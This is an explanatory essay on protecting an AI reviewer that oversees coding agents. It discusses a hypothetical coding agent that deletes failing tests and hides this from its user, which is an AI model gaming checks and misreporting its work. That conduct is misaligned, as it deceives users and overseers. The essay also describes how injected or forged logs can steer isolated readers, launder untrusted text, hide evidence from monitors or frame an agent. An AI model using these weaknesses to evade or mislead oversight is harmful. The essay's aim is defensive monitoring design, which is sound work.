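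CaMeL's interpreter attaches a "capability" to every value, which records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call. An injection that reaches the isolated reader can therefore change a variable's value, but it can't add a step to the program.

The reviewer's plan might be to ask the reader whether the excerpt shows a deletion, fetch the repository's history, check whether the test files disappeared, and report both results. The planner fixes these steps before the reader opens the excerpt, so the line about revoking access can't add another. But the planner also can't change the plan if the excerpt mentions a second repository that nobody knew about. Kolluri and colleagues call this the main difference between the systems. In CaMeL the plan can't depend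 on what the tools return, whereas the Fides planner can read a variable's contents and accept the restrictions that follow. CaMeL therefore seems better suited to routine checks and Fides to investigations.

CaMeL's developers also tested it on AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on that benchmark than three simpler defenses, which remove unneeded tools, mark off untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after it. The paper calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. Kolluri and colleagues, who want to reduce that loss, put it at up to 30% of completed tasks for defenses like Fides and CaMeL. Whether that is modest depends on how much harm an attack would do.

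Later work extends the pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* adapts it to systems of several agents, where planted text can pass from one agent to the next. *CaMeLoT* formally verifies the plan before running it. *Language-Based Agent Control* gives the reader tools as well, and uses labels to restrict those tools once the reader has seen untrusted data.

### An isolated reader with three answers

Suppose the planner uses the isolated reader to check whether the excerpt shows the agent deleting failing tests, and the reader can return only "tests deleted", "not deleted" or "unclear". A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits, so this one carries at most about 1.58 bits. The answer therefore cannot carry a command, a web address or a false explanation to the planner, however the excerpt is worded.

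If the planner can see when the reader crashes or times out, that failure becomes a fourth possible outcome and the limit rises to 2 bits, so the software should report every failure as "unclear". The limit applies to each question separately. Ten questions with three possible outcomes each can carry almost 16 bits, enough to pick out one of 59,049 possible messages, so the planner should fix a short list of questions in advance.

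The reader's answer stays untrusted however short it is. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, the reader's output takes the combined label of all its inputs, so nobody can use the reader to "launder" hostile text into trusted data. If the answer is "tests deleted", the reviewer may open the repository's history, copy the files and record the answer in its notes, but the policy does not allow access to be revoked on that answer alone.

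A designer using Fides could relax this policy on the grounds that 1.58 bits is very little information. That would be reasonable for deciding whether an email contains a meeting request, but a mistake for revoking access, because an attacker who wants the agent locked out needs only one particular answer, and 1.58 bits is enough to convey it. Limiting the format keeps out new commands, but a wrong answer to an important question is still just as harmful.

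The excerpt can also control an action by determining whether it runs. Suppose the plan contains the instruction "if the answer is 'tests deleted', revoke the agent's access". The revocation command contains no text from the excerpt, and the agent's name comes from a trusted record, so a program that checked only the command's arguments would allow it. *SPA* deals with this by giving each step the label of the condition that led to it, as well as the labels of its inputs.

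The formal guarantee for Fides has a similar gap in confidentiality. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers secrets the agent copies into an output but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. The paper proves a stronger property that covers these choices and allows for the randomness in a model's answers. Fides's designers had considered a guarantee of this kind but rejected it as too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then hardly use any tool with visible effects.

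### Isolation doesn't make the answer true

The reader's answer can be false because someone forged the excerpt, because the planted line steered the reader towards one of the three permitted answers, or because the reader misread a genuine log. Labels and checks don't detect any of these errors. Isolation keeps the item from directing the reviewer's actions, but the reviewer can be misled as easily as before.

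This is often acceptable for an email assistant, because it can do harm mostly through its actions. But a reviewer mainly produces verdicts. Fides normally checks labels only before tool calls, and its designers treat replies to the user as inconsequential, though they acknowledge that a hostile email could make the isolated reader return an empty summary. A reviewer with the same defaults could report that an agent had cheated, based only on a forged log, without any label check.

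The Fides team counted attacks according to the same priorities. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded a few more successes than the team did, including three against Fides with its checks switched on. The team reviewed these cases by hand and discounted them, partly because some attacks changed the wording of a text without changing what the agent did or revealing anything confidential. That is a sensible way to score an assistant, but in a review the changed wording could be the finding itself. The team's count of zero successful attacks with the checks on is therefore good evidence that hostile text won't take over a reviewer's tools, but very weak evidence that it won't corrupt the reviewer's judgment.

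Designers can fix part of this by treating the verdict as a consequential action. The policy could block a finding of misconduct unless a trusted source, such as the repository's history, independently supports it. It could also require the report to print the label next to the answer, so that a human reads "tests deleted (unverified excerpt)". These rules don't make the answer more accurate, but they make it harder to mistake for an established fact.

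### Why labels spread

Mixing trusted and untrusted data produces data labelled untrusted, and further mixing cannot remove that label. In ordinary software the damage is limited, because an analyst can trace which variables feed into which results. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) explains that this tracing fails for language models because any word in the input might slightly influence any word in the output, so a cautious system has to assume that it did.

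When the reviewer reads one unsigned excerpt, its notes become untrusted. If it saves the notes to memory and consults them during the next review, that review becomes untrusted too. After a week or so, nearly everything carries the same label, so the label can't help tell a forged log from a signed one. Researchers call this label creep. The middle column of the table above shows its effect on an agent with labels and checks but no hidden variables, whose performance on the Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

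Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated more than 9,000 tasks to test whether a better arrangement of agents can prevent a "sensitive" label from spreading. Each task consisted of up to 20 interdependent tool calls, divided among several agents. Some calls introduced the label, and the researchers measured the share of all calls that ended up with it. They compared each arrangement with an ideal one, in which agents communicate directly whenever one needs another's results and never otherwise.

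With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing all messages through a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points of avoidable spread, and connecting the agents in a ring added about 3. More direct connections reduced the spread. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, as did using more agents, though the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. For the reviewer, these results suggest having one agent read all the doubtful material.

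However, labels kept spreading even in the ideal arrangement. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs some way to remove labels. They did not use a real language model, and their labels marked secrecy, while the reviewer's labels mark trust. Both kinds of label combine by the same rule, so the conclusion should apply to the reviewer too, though the percentages may not.

### Tracking influence more finely

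An alternative is to find out which inputs mattered and pass on only their labels. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this in two steps. First, before the agent's next move, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that seem relevant. The screener is either a second language model that judges relevance or a small neural network that looks at attention scores, which measure how much weight a model gave to each part of its input. Second, the software combines the labels of the relevant parts and masks anything whose label is more restrictive than the combined one. The agent then makes its move using what remains.

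Because of the masking, the screener doesn't have to be right. If it wrongly ignores an untrusted web page and labels the agent's move "trusted", the software hides the page so that it can't influence the move. If the screener wrongly includes the page, the move becomes untrusted and the policy may block it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the screener's mistakes can make the agent less useful but not less secure.

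RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy in tests on 629 combinations of user task and attack from AgentDojo. Under attack, it completed 1 to 3 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent. With no attack, the loss was 7.4 points using attention scores and 10 points using the second model. RTBAS did much worse on Slack, completing only 33% and 22% of tasks, because many of those tasks involve acting on text from a website. It roughly doubled the running time in the banking tests.

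The masking has a drawback that matters more for an overseer than for an assistant. The screener reads the whole conversation, including the hostile parts, so planted text could persuade it that an incriminating log is irrelevant. The software would then hide the log, and the reviewer would clear the agent without seeing it. RTBAS's security claim would still hold, since no unauthorized action would occur, but RTBAS does not ensure that the reviewer sees all the evidence.

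*GIF*, short for geometric information flow, replaces the yes-or-no label with an amount measured in bits. Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a list of numbers. Štorek and colleagues ask how far the model's prediction of the next word would move if someone nudged the numbers for one passage slightly. If the prediction hardly moves, little information flows from that passage. They compute

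GIF = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

where τ is the size of the nudges and each λᵢ measures how strongly the prediction responds to a nudge in one direction. A direction with no effect adds nothing to the total, and a direction in which τλᵢ equals 3 adds one bit. In their example, a hiring assistant recommends an unqualified applicant because of an instruction hidden in the applicant's CV. The hidden instruction contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, the employer's own criteria contribute 27, and the rest of the text contributes 16.

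Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that this quantity doesn't understate the true flow as the nudges become very small. The guarantee covers only tiny changes to the existing text, but an attacker can write a completely different log. A low score therefore doesn't show that the reviewer would have reached the same verdict without the excerpt. The exact value is also too slow to calculate in practice, so the system estimates it, and the guarantee then holds only with a chosen probability.

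It works quite well, though, for finding suspicious influence. *GIF* ranked input words by their influence and used the ranking to separate successful attacks from everything else, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the top five words on AgentDojo, it averaged 0.75 across six models, compared with 0.56 for the attention method from RTBAS. With the top 50 words, the scores were 0.91 and 0.84. The attention method did better on one of the six models. The test used an answer key that marked which words belonged to the attack, and it compared only the rankings, so it isn't evidence against the masking in RTBAS.

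A real system has no answer key, so Štorek and colleagues pass the most influential passages to a language model, which decides whether to allow the action. An 8-billion-parameter model with this help matched GPT-5.5 on two of the three benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost. But the final decision then depends on a model's judgment again, which information-flow control was supposed to avoid. An overseer could use *GIF* to decide which passages need a closer look and use the stricter labels to block dangerous actions.

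*Sightline* (2026) also derives an upper limit on influence from attention weights. The limit includes indirect routes, in which one passage affects a second and the second affects the output. If no later part of the text draws on a passage, that passage's measured influence is zero. This guarantee is local as well.

*AgentKernel* (2026) gives each item saved in an agent's memory the labels of only the sources that support it. A more cautious approach gives everything from a session the worst label in that session, which is safe but leaves interactive agents almost unusable. With separate labels, the reviewer's note about a signed log could stay trusted even if the reviewer had read the excerpt in the same hour. However, the system has to match notes to sources correctly. An attacker who deliberately blurs the boundary between two sources could get an item labeled as more trustworthy than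 it is, which can't happen when the whole session shares one label.

### Who may upgrade a label

Finer tracking slows the spread of labels, but the reviewer will sometimes need to turn an untrusted item into a trusted one, which security researchers call endorsement. The main requirement is that the item can't cause its own upgrade. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a label stays in place until the data meets a release rule written in advance. A model may point to evidence that bears on the rule, but the model's explanation can't clear the label. Otherwise an attacker could get a hostile log trusted just by convincing one model that it was harmless.

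Software shouldn't upgrade a file just because an automatic detector finds no injected text in it, since a clean scan is weak evidence. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attackers got around 12 defenses that rely on training or detection, and beat a combination of two trained defenses every time.

In Prudentia, the planner can ask the user to endorse a hidden text before opening it. If the user agrees, the software relabels the text as trusted, and the planner's conversation stays trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten chores, which the user can endorse once instead of approving each action separately. The endorsement also covers any line the user skimmed over, so endorsing a short passage is safer than endorsing a whole file.

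Evidence about an item's source can also justify upgrading it to a less restrictive label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a signature on technical documentation, or on a code change from a known maintainer, could justify this. If the company's logging server produced a signed original that matched the excerpt, software could upgrade the excerpt without asking anyone. The excerpt could then influence actions, whether or not the log was correct.

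Many labels wrongly mark content as trusted from the start. Zhong and colleagues labelled the user's own text as trusted, so RTBAS didn't track one of the AgentDojo attacks they tested, which was in that text. Microsoft's experimental labels for GitHub mark content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. That makes sense against strangers, who can't write to a private repository, but the accused coding agent can, so its comments and commit messages would reach the reviewer as trusted data.

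An overseer therefore needs each piece of text labeled by who could have written it, with the agent under review counted as an untrusted author. Even a signed log needs these labels, because the logging software writes the times and command names itself but copies in whatever the agent's programs printed, and the agent can make a program print anything. When the signed original arrives, the reviewer should mark the times and command names as trusted and leave the printed output untrusted.

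## Reasoning about an item whose reliability is unknown

Labels and isolated readers keep the excerpt from triggering any action, but the reviewer still has to decide what to think about the agent, given a log that may or may not be real. In *Benefits of Commitment in Hierarchical Inference*, Qiu, Luu and Stocker describe a human tendency to commit to one interpretation of what caused the evidence instead of considering all of them. As their title suggests, they think this habit has some benefits. But a reviewer with that habit would decide early that the log is real, or fake, and then reason as if it had checked.

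The alternative is to work out what follows if the item is reliable and what follows if it is not, and to keep the two sets of conclusions separate. This takes very little arithmetic, but it is easy to get wrong once a second item arrives.

### Two branches and a weight

The reviewer first writes down the open question of whether the excerpt is the agent's own log from this run. It then estimates how likely it is that the agent deleted failing tests and hid this from its user, once assuming the excerpt is that log and once assuming it is not.

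If the log is genuine, the chance of misconduct is 95%. The remaining 5% covers innocent explanations, such as the user having asked for those tests to be removed. If the log is forged, which here means it came from anywhere other than this run, it gives no information about what the agent did. The reviewer then returns to its estimate from before the excerpt arrived, say 5%. The estimate doesn't fall to zero, because someone could forge a log to frame an agent that did misbehave.

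After reading the contents, the reviewer puts the chance that the log is genuine at 40%. The overall chance of misconduct is each branch's answer multiplied by the weight of that branch:

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41

The reviewer has to estimate the 40% after reading the excerpt, because its contents are evidence of where it came from. Suppose a company has received 2,600 unsigned log files over the years, of which 2,400 were genuine and 200 forged, and that 5% of its agents cheat. Before opening a file, the reviewer should consider it 92% likely to be genuine. But most genuine logs are dull, and forgers mostly send incriminating ones.

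| | Files received | Files showing a deletion | Cases of misconduct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 2,400 | 120 | 114 |
| Forged | 200 | 180 | 9 |
| Total | 2,600 | 300 | 123 |

Of the 300 files that show a deletion, 120 (40%) are genuine and 123 (41%) involve misconduct. A reviewer that kept using 92% as the weight would put the chance of misconduct at 88%, more than twice the correct figure.

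The reviewer should record the 95%, the 5% and the 40%, and keep separate notes for the two branches. This is particularly important for a language model, because whatever it wrote while assuming that the log is genuine stays in its context and may influence what it writes about the forged branch. A developer can avoid the problem by giving each branch to a fresh copy of the model.

### A second excerpt from the same sender

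The next morning the same sender sends another excerpt, in which the agent notes that the run will pass only without those tests. If the sender's material is genuine, almost no innocent explanation remains, so the genuine branch rises to 99%. The forged branch stays at 5%. The weight also stays at 40%, assuming that someone who could fake one excerpt could just as easily fake two.

0.40 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.426

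So the answer is about 43%. A quite damning piece of text has moved the total by less than two points, which feels wrong, but it is hard to see what else it could do. Even if the sender supplied enough material to put the genuine branch at 100%, the total would only reach 43%. The doubt about the sender holds it down, and more text of the same kind doesn't reduce that doubt. (If the new excerpt contained details that only the real log could contain, and the reviewer could check them, the 40% should rise. The reviewer would then be changing the weight, and should say so in its notes.)

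A reviewer that kept only the 41% remembers that the original excerpt raised its estimate from 5% to 41%. In odds (the chance of something divided by the chance of its opposite), that is a move from 5/95 to 41/59, or a factor of about 13. The new excerpt looks at least as bad, so the reviewer multiplies the odds by 13 again and gets about 90%. This treats the new excerpt's chance of being genuine as independent of the original's. A figure near 90% would be right if an unconnected person had sent equally strong material by another route.

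A more careful reviewer can still go wrong. It notices that the new excerpt moves the genuine branch from 95% to 99%, which multiplies the odds by 5.2, and applies that factor to the 41% to get 78%. The factor is correct only if the log is genuine, but the 41% also includes the cases in which it isn't.

The same method works when the reviewer can't tell whether two senders are the same person. If there is an even chance, after reading both excerpts, that they share a source, the overall figure is halfway between 43% and 90%, or about 66%.

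Several layers of summary often hide a shared source. Fränken, Valentin and colleagues warn in *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* that evidence can become inflated as it passes along when testimony depends on other people's beliefs as much as on first-hand information. Their rational standard adjusts each communication for the path it took. Teams of AI reviewers could easily run into this problem. If five of them read the same excerpt and each reports a 41% chance of misconduct, a coordinator that treats the reports as independent will multiply the odds by 13 five times and end up more than 99.99% sure of misconduct because of one unsigned text file.

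### Two cases that both come to 41%

Suppose another reviewer has a signed log that is certainly genuine. It shows an agent deleting tests that may have been obsolete, and the reviewer puts the chance of misconduct at 41%. On a dashboard, this case looks identical to the unsigned excerpt.

New evidence can affect the two 41% estimates differently. If the logging server has a signed original that matches the unsigned excerpt, the estimate for that case rises to 95%, or 99% if the later excerpt matches too. If the server's records show that the sender made the material up, it falls to 5%. The estimate for the case about obsolete tests stays at 41% whatever the server's records show, but a conversation with the user would probably settle it. Someone who inherits only the 41% figure can't tell which check is worth making, or update correctly on the result, without rereading everything.

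The blended figure is still the right one to use when the reviewer needs a single probability, for example to compare this case with others. But storing it in place of the numbers that produced it is a mistake.

### Chains of doubtful steps

The reviewer infers a deletion from the text of the log, then misconduct from the deletion, and either step can fail. Scholars of evidence call this cascaded inference. Schum and Martin studied it as it arises in court trials in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*. They derived formulas for combining the components of such evidence into a single measure of its value, and ran experiments on how people judge it.

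The likelihood ratio, a common measure of the value of evidence, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the agent cheated than if it didn't. Fewer than 8% of the company's 2,600 files are forged, but the forgeries remove most of the value of a file that shows a deletion. Among the genuine files alone, a deletion appears for 114 of the 120 cheating agents and only 6 of the 2,280 honest ones, a ratio of 361. With the forgeries included, a deletion appears for 123 of 130 cheating agents and 177 of 2,470 honest ones, and the ratio drops to 13.

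For a chain of two steps, the general formula is

likelihood ratio = (a + k) / (b + k), where k = 1 / (h/f − 1)

Here a is the chance of a deletion if the agent cheated, and b is the chance of a deletion if it didn't. The chance that a file shows a deletion is h if one happened and f if none did. In the example, a is 0.95, b is 0.0026, h is 0.992 and f is 0.069, so k is 0.075 and the formula gives 13 again.

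The drop is so steep because honest agents almost never delete failing tests, so b is tiny, and adding 0.075 to it makes the formula's denominator about thirty times larger. Doubt about the source therefore weakens the evidence most when the alleged act is one that innocent agents almost never commit. A perfect source's report of the deletion would be 19 times stronger evidence than its report of an act that one honest agent in twenty commits, but with this source the deletion report is only about 1.6 times stronger.

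The likelihood ratio can't exceed h/f, which is about 14 here, no matter how shocking the alleged act is. An overseer that reacts to the seriousness of an accusation before considering who made it is likely to give it too much weight, and someone who wants an agent shut down has a strong incentive to make the accusation serious.

Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, studied a harder case, in which several unreliable sources report on the same event, sometimes confirming and sometimes contradicting one another. They derived adjusted likelihood ratios for the whole set of reports. Agreement among independent sources can make up for the weakness of each one, but only on whether the reported event happened. If ten unconnected people confirmed that the agent deleted the tests, the reviewer could be practically certain of the deletion and still be only 95% sure of misconduct,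 because the agent's reason for deleting them would remain in doubt.

### When the evidence about the log is itself uncertain

Conditioning, the usual rule for learning from evidence, assumes that you learn something for certain. If the reviewer learned for certain that the log is genuine, it would drop the forged branch and move to 95%. Evidence about logs rarely provides that certainty. If an engineer glances at the excerpt and says the format looks right, the reviewer becomes somewhat more confident without being sure of anything new. Taroni and colleagues, writing about evidence in law, call this soft evidence, and quote Schum's question about how to revise a belief when the evidence is "not a proposition but a probability distribution".

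The philosopher C. I. Lewis thought this couldn't be done. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science* explains, Richard Jeffrey showed how to do it. Under Jeffrey's rule, the new probability of misconduct is

P_new(misconduct) = P(misconduct | genuine) × P_new(genuine) + P(misconduct | forged) × P_new(forged)

where the vertical bar means "if". This is the branch calculation with new weights. If the engineer's remark raises the chance that the log is genuine from 40% to 60%, the chance of misconduct becomes 0.57 + 0.02, or 59%.

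The rule works only if the new information changes the weights but not the answers within the branches. The engineer's remark meets this condition because it concerns the file's format, not what the agent was doing. The sender's later excerpt doesn't, because it moved the answer in the genuine branch from 95% to 99%, so the reviewer had to recalculate that branch before weighting it. Checking whether an item changes the weights or a branch helps prevent double counting.

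The common argument for updating this way, according to Trpin, rests on a proof about betting. Anyone who follows a different rule can be offered a "dynamic Dutch book", a series of bets over time that each look fair to that person but together guarantee a loss. The argument is relevant to a reviewer who places no bets, because the reviewer's estimates guide decisions made at different times, and inconsistent estimates can produce a set of decisions that is bad whatever the truth about the log.

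A more practical problem is that people can mean different things by the same stated probability. *Learning from soft evidence* (Koops, 2022) compares Jeffrey's rule with Judea Pearl's. Suppose a checking tool returns "70% genuine" for the original excerpt. Under Jeffrey's rule, 70% is the new overall belief that the excerpt is genuine, with everything else already taken into account, so the chance of misconduct is 68%. Under Pearl's rule, the figure describes only the strength of this check, which favors "genuine" by 70 to 30. The reviewer combines that with its earlier 40% belief that the excerpt is genuine and gets 61% for genuineness and 60% for misconduct.

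The two rules answer different questions, so neither is a mistake, but a bare "70%" doesn't show which question the tool answered. Whoever builds the tool should state whether it had access to the rest of the file. If it did, applying Pearl's rule to its output would count that other evidence twice.

### Storing conclusions with their assumptions

Besides probabilities, a reviewer records ordinary conclusions, such as that the agent deleted three files. Only some of these conclusions depend on the log. Programs called truth maintenance systems have tracked such dependencies since the 1970s.

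Jon Doyle built an influential truth maintenance system in 1979. A separate program, the problem solver, draws the inferences, and the system stores each one with its justification, meaning the statements it came from. It marks every statement either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). When two believed statements contradict each other, it traces the justifications back to an assumption that contributed to the conflict and retracts that assumption. The name "truth maintenance" is misleading because, as Doyle later pointed out, the system ensures only that the stored beliefs are acceptable given their justifications. By then he was calling it a reason maintenance system. It would mark a conclusion "in" even if that conclusion was validly drawn from a forged log.

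Doyle's system is also awkward for keeping a question open, because it can represent only one consistent state of belief at a time. It can treat the log as genuine or as forged, but it can't compare the consequences of the two. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) removed this restriction. De Kleer had been writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits, which start by assuming that every component works and then look for conflicting predictions. These programs have to work with several contradictory assumptions at once, and he writes that his new system "was born out of frustration" with the existing ones.

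In de Kleer's system, each statement carries a label listing the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Suppose the reviewer has now looked at the repository's history and found that three test files disappeared during the run. (That would also make the log more likely to be genuine, so the 41% would need redoing.) The reviewer works with five assumptions:

- G: the excerpt is the agent's log from this run.
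- F: the excerpt is forged.
- H: the repository's history is accurate.
- T: the missing tests were failing when they disappeared.
- U: the user had not asked for their removal.

| Statement in the reviewer's notes | Sets of assumptions that support it |
|---|---|
| The file has not changed since 14:02 | none needed |
| The agent reported that the tests pass | none needed |
| The agent deleted three test files | {G} or {H} |
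| The agent hid a failure from its user | {G, U} or {H, T, U} |
| Somebody tried to frame the agent | {F} |

The table shows which claims depend on the log. If G turns out to be false, the claim about the deletion still holds, because the repository's history supports it independently. The claim that the agent hid a failure also holds, but only if T is true. The log had been the evidence for T, so someone should find out whether those tests were failing. The system can keep the claim that somebody framed the agent in the same table as the claims against the agent.

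It does have to stop anyone from combining statements that can't all be true. De Kleer calls a set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction a "nogood". G and F form one. If the agent's developer produced a server record showing that the machine was off at the time printed on the log, then G and the accuracy of that record would form another. A nogood shows that at least one of its members is false but not which one, so the server record wouldn't establish that G is false unless the reviewer had reason to trust it more than the log.

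These labels also suit an overseer because they do not depend on the order in which the assumptions and justifications arrive. A reviewer that read the log before the repository's history would end up with the same table as one that read the history first.

### How many branches?

Each yes-or-no question can double the number of branches, so ten questions can produce 1,024 branches and twenty can produce more than a million. De Kleer gives the same count for his system, in which n assumptions allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

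He still reports that the system is practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions, and his reasons mostly apply to a reviewer too. A conclusion that holds under G also holds under G and U, or G and T, so the system records it once under the smallest set that supports it. When most combinations are impossible, a small nogood usually rules out many of them at once. The hard cases are those in which a very large number of combinations have different consequences.

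Many questions also matter only if another question has a particular answer. If the log is forged, nobody needs to ask whether its timestamps are in the right time zone. A chain of three such questions gives four branches instead of eight. When an investigation has a dozen unrelated doubtful items, the branches can't be reduced this way, and the reviewer has to choose which questions to branch on. It should favor those whose answers would change its conclusion. It can account for the others in its probabilities, as it already does with the 5% for innocent explanations.

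De Kleer's original labels show which combinations are possible but not how likely each one is. De Kleer and Williams (1987) added probabilities to the same method to help diagnose faulty devices. A reviewer that keeps both the table and the weights does roughly the same, with a log and a repository in place of circuit components.

### Is suspending judgment the same as being 41% sure?

So far, leaving open whether an item is reliable has meant assigning a probability to its being reliable and keeping both possibilities in the analysis. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who does this has suspended judgment, and the answer affects what a reviewer's report should contain.

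On the simplest view, to suspend judgment is to have a middling credence, or degree of belief. Del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, calls the broadest version of this the Broad View. It counts any precise credence strictly between 0 and 1 as suspension, so a reviewer at 99.9% would be suspending judgment, as would one at 41%. A report written on this view needs to give only the reviewer's credence.

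McGrath's *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?* gives several reasons to reject the idea that suspending judgment is just having a middling credence. You might have a credence of 0.4 that your neighbor's middle name was Alfred, stuck in your head for no good reason. If you aren't looking into it and don't care, it seems odd to say you're suspending judgment. Conversely, a newcomer to a technical field may suspend judgment on one of its controversies while having no idea what probability to assign. A reviewer facing a log format it has never seen could be in the same position, and would have to invent a number if the report required one.

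Del Rio thinks that a well-known argument against the Broad View by the philosopher Jane Friedman fails because it conflates two notions of rationality. But he agrees with her that no account based on precise credences alone is plausible. A recent proposal by Eder and a co-author is still based on credence but adds the person's higher-order perspective on it. A report that followed this proposal would give the 41% along with the reviewer's opinion of that figure, for instance that the 40% behind it is an unchecked guess.

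Friedman (2024) argues in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* that to suspend judgment is to have an attitude toward a question. Her first argument is that people believe that grass is green, but they suspend judgment about whether it is, and "whether" introduces a question. She denies that the attitude is toward the possible answers, because someone can suspend judgment about what the earth's core is made of without having the concept of sulfur, and so without being able to think about every possible answer.

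She then makes the stronger claim that suspending judgment resembles curiosity and always involves at least a mild interest in the answer. Suspending judgment puts the question on what she calls a "to-answer list". It doesn't require active investigation, since people stay curious for years about things they never look up. She says that someone with no opinion on a question and no interest in it is in the null state.

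The null state is a useful category for a reviewer because an agent's run may produce thousands of log lines that nobody has formed an opinion about, and a report that listed them all as "suspended" would make the few that matter hard to find. On Friedman's view, the report should write out the questions that the reviewer has opened, such as "Is this excerpt the agent's log from this run?"

McGrath accepts that suspension is about questions but denies that it requires curiosity. His example is someone deciding whether to fire an employee, with decisive evidence due next week. She worries she will jump to a conclusion, so she stops wondering about it until the evidence comes. McGrath thinks she is still suspending judgment. Friedman replies that if a genie really wiped out all her interest, she would be back in the null state. Friedman also concedes that intuition can't settle such cases,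 because suspension isn't familiar enough in everyday psychology. That seems right, so the dispute depends on which account is more useful.

McGrath proposes instead that suspending judgment means postponing it, usually until some condition is met. A baseball umpire trying to call a pitch is inquiring as hard as he can, but he isn't suspending judgment, because he is about to judge. A juror who follows the instruction to wait for all the evidence is suspending judgment, whatever she thinks of the evidence so far. McGrath calls suspension, unlike curiosity, "judgment-allergic". He proposes the word "agnostic" for someone who merely has a middling credence and no plan to return to the question.

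McGrath and Friedman also disagree about interruptions. Suppose someone starts to consider a question for the first time and faints. McGrath thinks she never got as far as suspending judgment. Friedman once argued the same but now thinks that anyone who is wondering about a question is already suspending judgment about it. A review process that crashes halfway through the excerpt is in much the same position as the person who faints. Whichever philosopher is right, the record should distinguish a reviewer that decided to wait from one that stopped, because only the first can report what it is waiting for.

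On McGrath's account, a report can accurately call an item "under review" only if someone intends to return to it when a particular thing happens, and the report has to name that thing. A reviewer that is at 41% and has no plan to look again is agnostic and should report that. This view is the most demanding for the report's writer, but it is probably the most useful for oversight because it exposes questions that everyone assumes someone else is pursuing.

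The fact that a signed log will arrive tomorrow seems a good reason not to judge today, which is puzzling because that fact isn't evidence for or against misconduct. *Suspension in Inquiry* tries to explain this by distinguishing transitional attitudes, which people form partway through deliberation, from terminal ones, which they form as its conclusion. It argues that the two need different kinds of justification. A 41% estimate that the reviewer writes down while waiting for the logging server is transitional, and the report should mark it as such.

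The reviewer can satisfy most of these philosophers at once, because one report can contain a question, a set of numbers and a condition. Before anyone had looked at the repository, the report on the two excerpts could have read: "Are these excerpts the agent's log from this run? This question is still open. We estimate a 40% chance that they are, but we have not checked that estimate. The chance of misconduct is 99% if they are and 5% if they are not. Both excerpts came from the same sender. We will make no finding on misconduct until the logging server's original arrives."

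## Choosing what to do before the doubt is resolved

A reviewer that makes no finding on misconduct still has to decide what to do about the agent. Suppose the agent has merge rights, which let it add code to the company's product without asking anyone. It will keep using them while the reviewer waits for the signed log from the logging server. Leaving those rights in place is also a decision, and a guilty agent would prefer it.

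The reviewer can choose well without knowing whether the agent cheated. It estimates how much each action would gain or lose in either case, then weights those estimates by how likely each case is.

### Two actions at 41%

After the first excerpt, the chance of misconduct was 41%. The reviewer can suspend the agent's merge rights for a day, so that a person has to approve each change. This saves ten hours of cleaning up bad code if the agent cheated, and the delay wastes two hours if it didn't. The reviewer could instead order a full rollback, which deletes everything the agent has contributed this month. That saves 40 hours if the agent cheated, but if it was honest, the rollback loses 50 hours by destroying good work and whatever colleagues have built on it.

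Suspension: 0.41 × 10 − 0.59 × 2 = +2.9

Rollback: 0.41 × 40 − 0.59 × 50 = −13.1

If it can choose only one, the reviewer should suspend the merge rights. In general, an action beats doing nothing when the chance of misconduct is higher than

cost if innocent / (cost if innocent + gain if guilty)

which is 2/12, or 17%, for the suspension and 50/90, or 56%, for the rollback. (The rollback beats the suspension only above 62%, because by then the suspension is worth something too.) The same log therefore justifies one action and not the other, and the reviewer doesn't have to believe the log to act on it.

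The hours are guesses, but the choice isn't very sensitive to them. At 41%, the suspension would still be worthwhile if it wasted six hours instead of two, and the rollback would have to save more than 70 hours to break even.

The thresholds differ so much because a suspension is easy to undo. A mistaken suspension does harm only until someone corrects it, so reversible protective steps need less proof than lasting ones. Similarly, police can arrest someone on much weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict. An overseer can also make an action easier to reverse. If the reviewer archives the agent's work before the rollback so that it can be restored fairly quickly, a mistaken rollback might lose 20 hours instead of 50. The threshold then drops to 33%, and the rollback becomes the better option, with an expected value of +4.6.

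A reversible step can last indefinitely if nobody reverses it. Suppose the suspension wastes two hours of users' time each day if the agent is innocent, and nearly all of its benefit comes on the first day. By the end of the fourth day, an innocent agent's users have lost eight hours and the threshold for suspension has risen to 44%, so 41% is no longer enough. When the reviewer imposes the suspension, it should set it to end after three days.

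### What a check is worth

The reviewer might ask an engineer to find the signed original on the logging server, which would settle whether the log is genuine. If it is, the chance of misconduct is 95%, and the rollback is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 50, or 35.5 hours. If it isn't, the chance is 5% and the reviewer should leave the agent alone, which is worth 0 hours. The log has a 40% chance of being genuine, so checking before acting has an expected value of 0.40 × 35.5, or 14.2 hours. Without the check, the reviewer's best option is worth 2.9 hours. The check is therefore worth up to about 11.3 hours of work.

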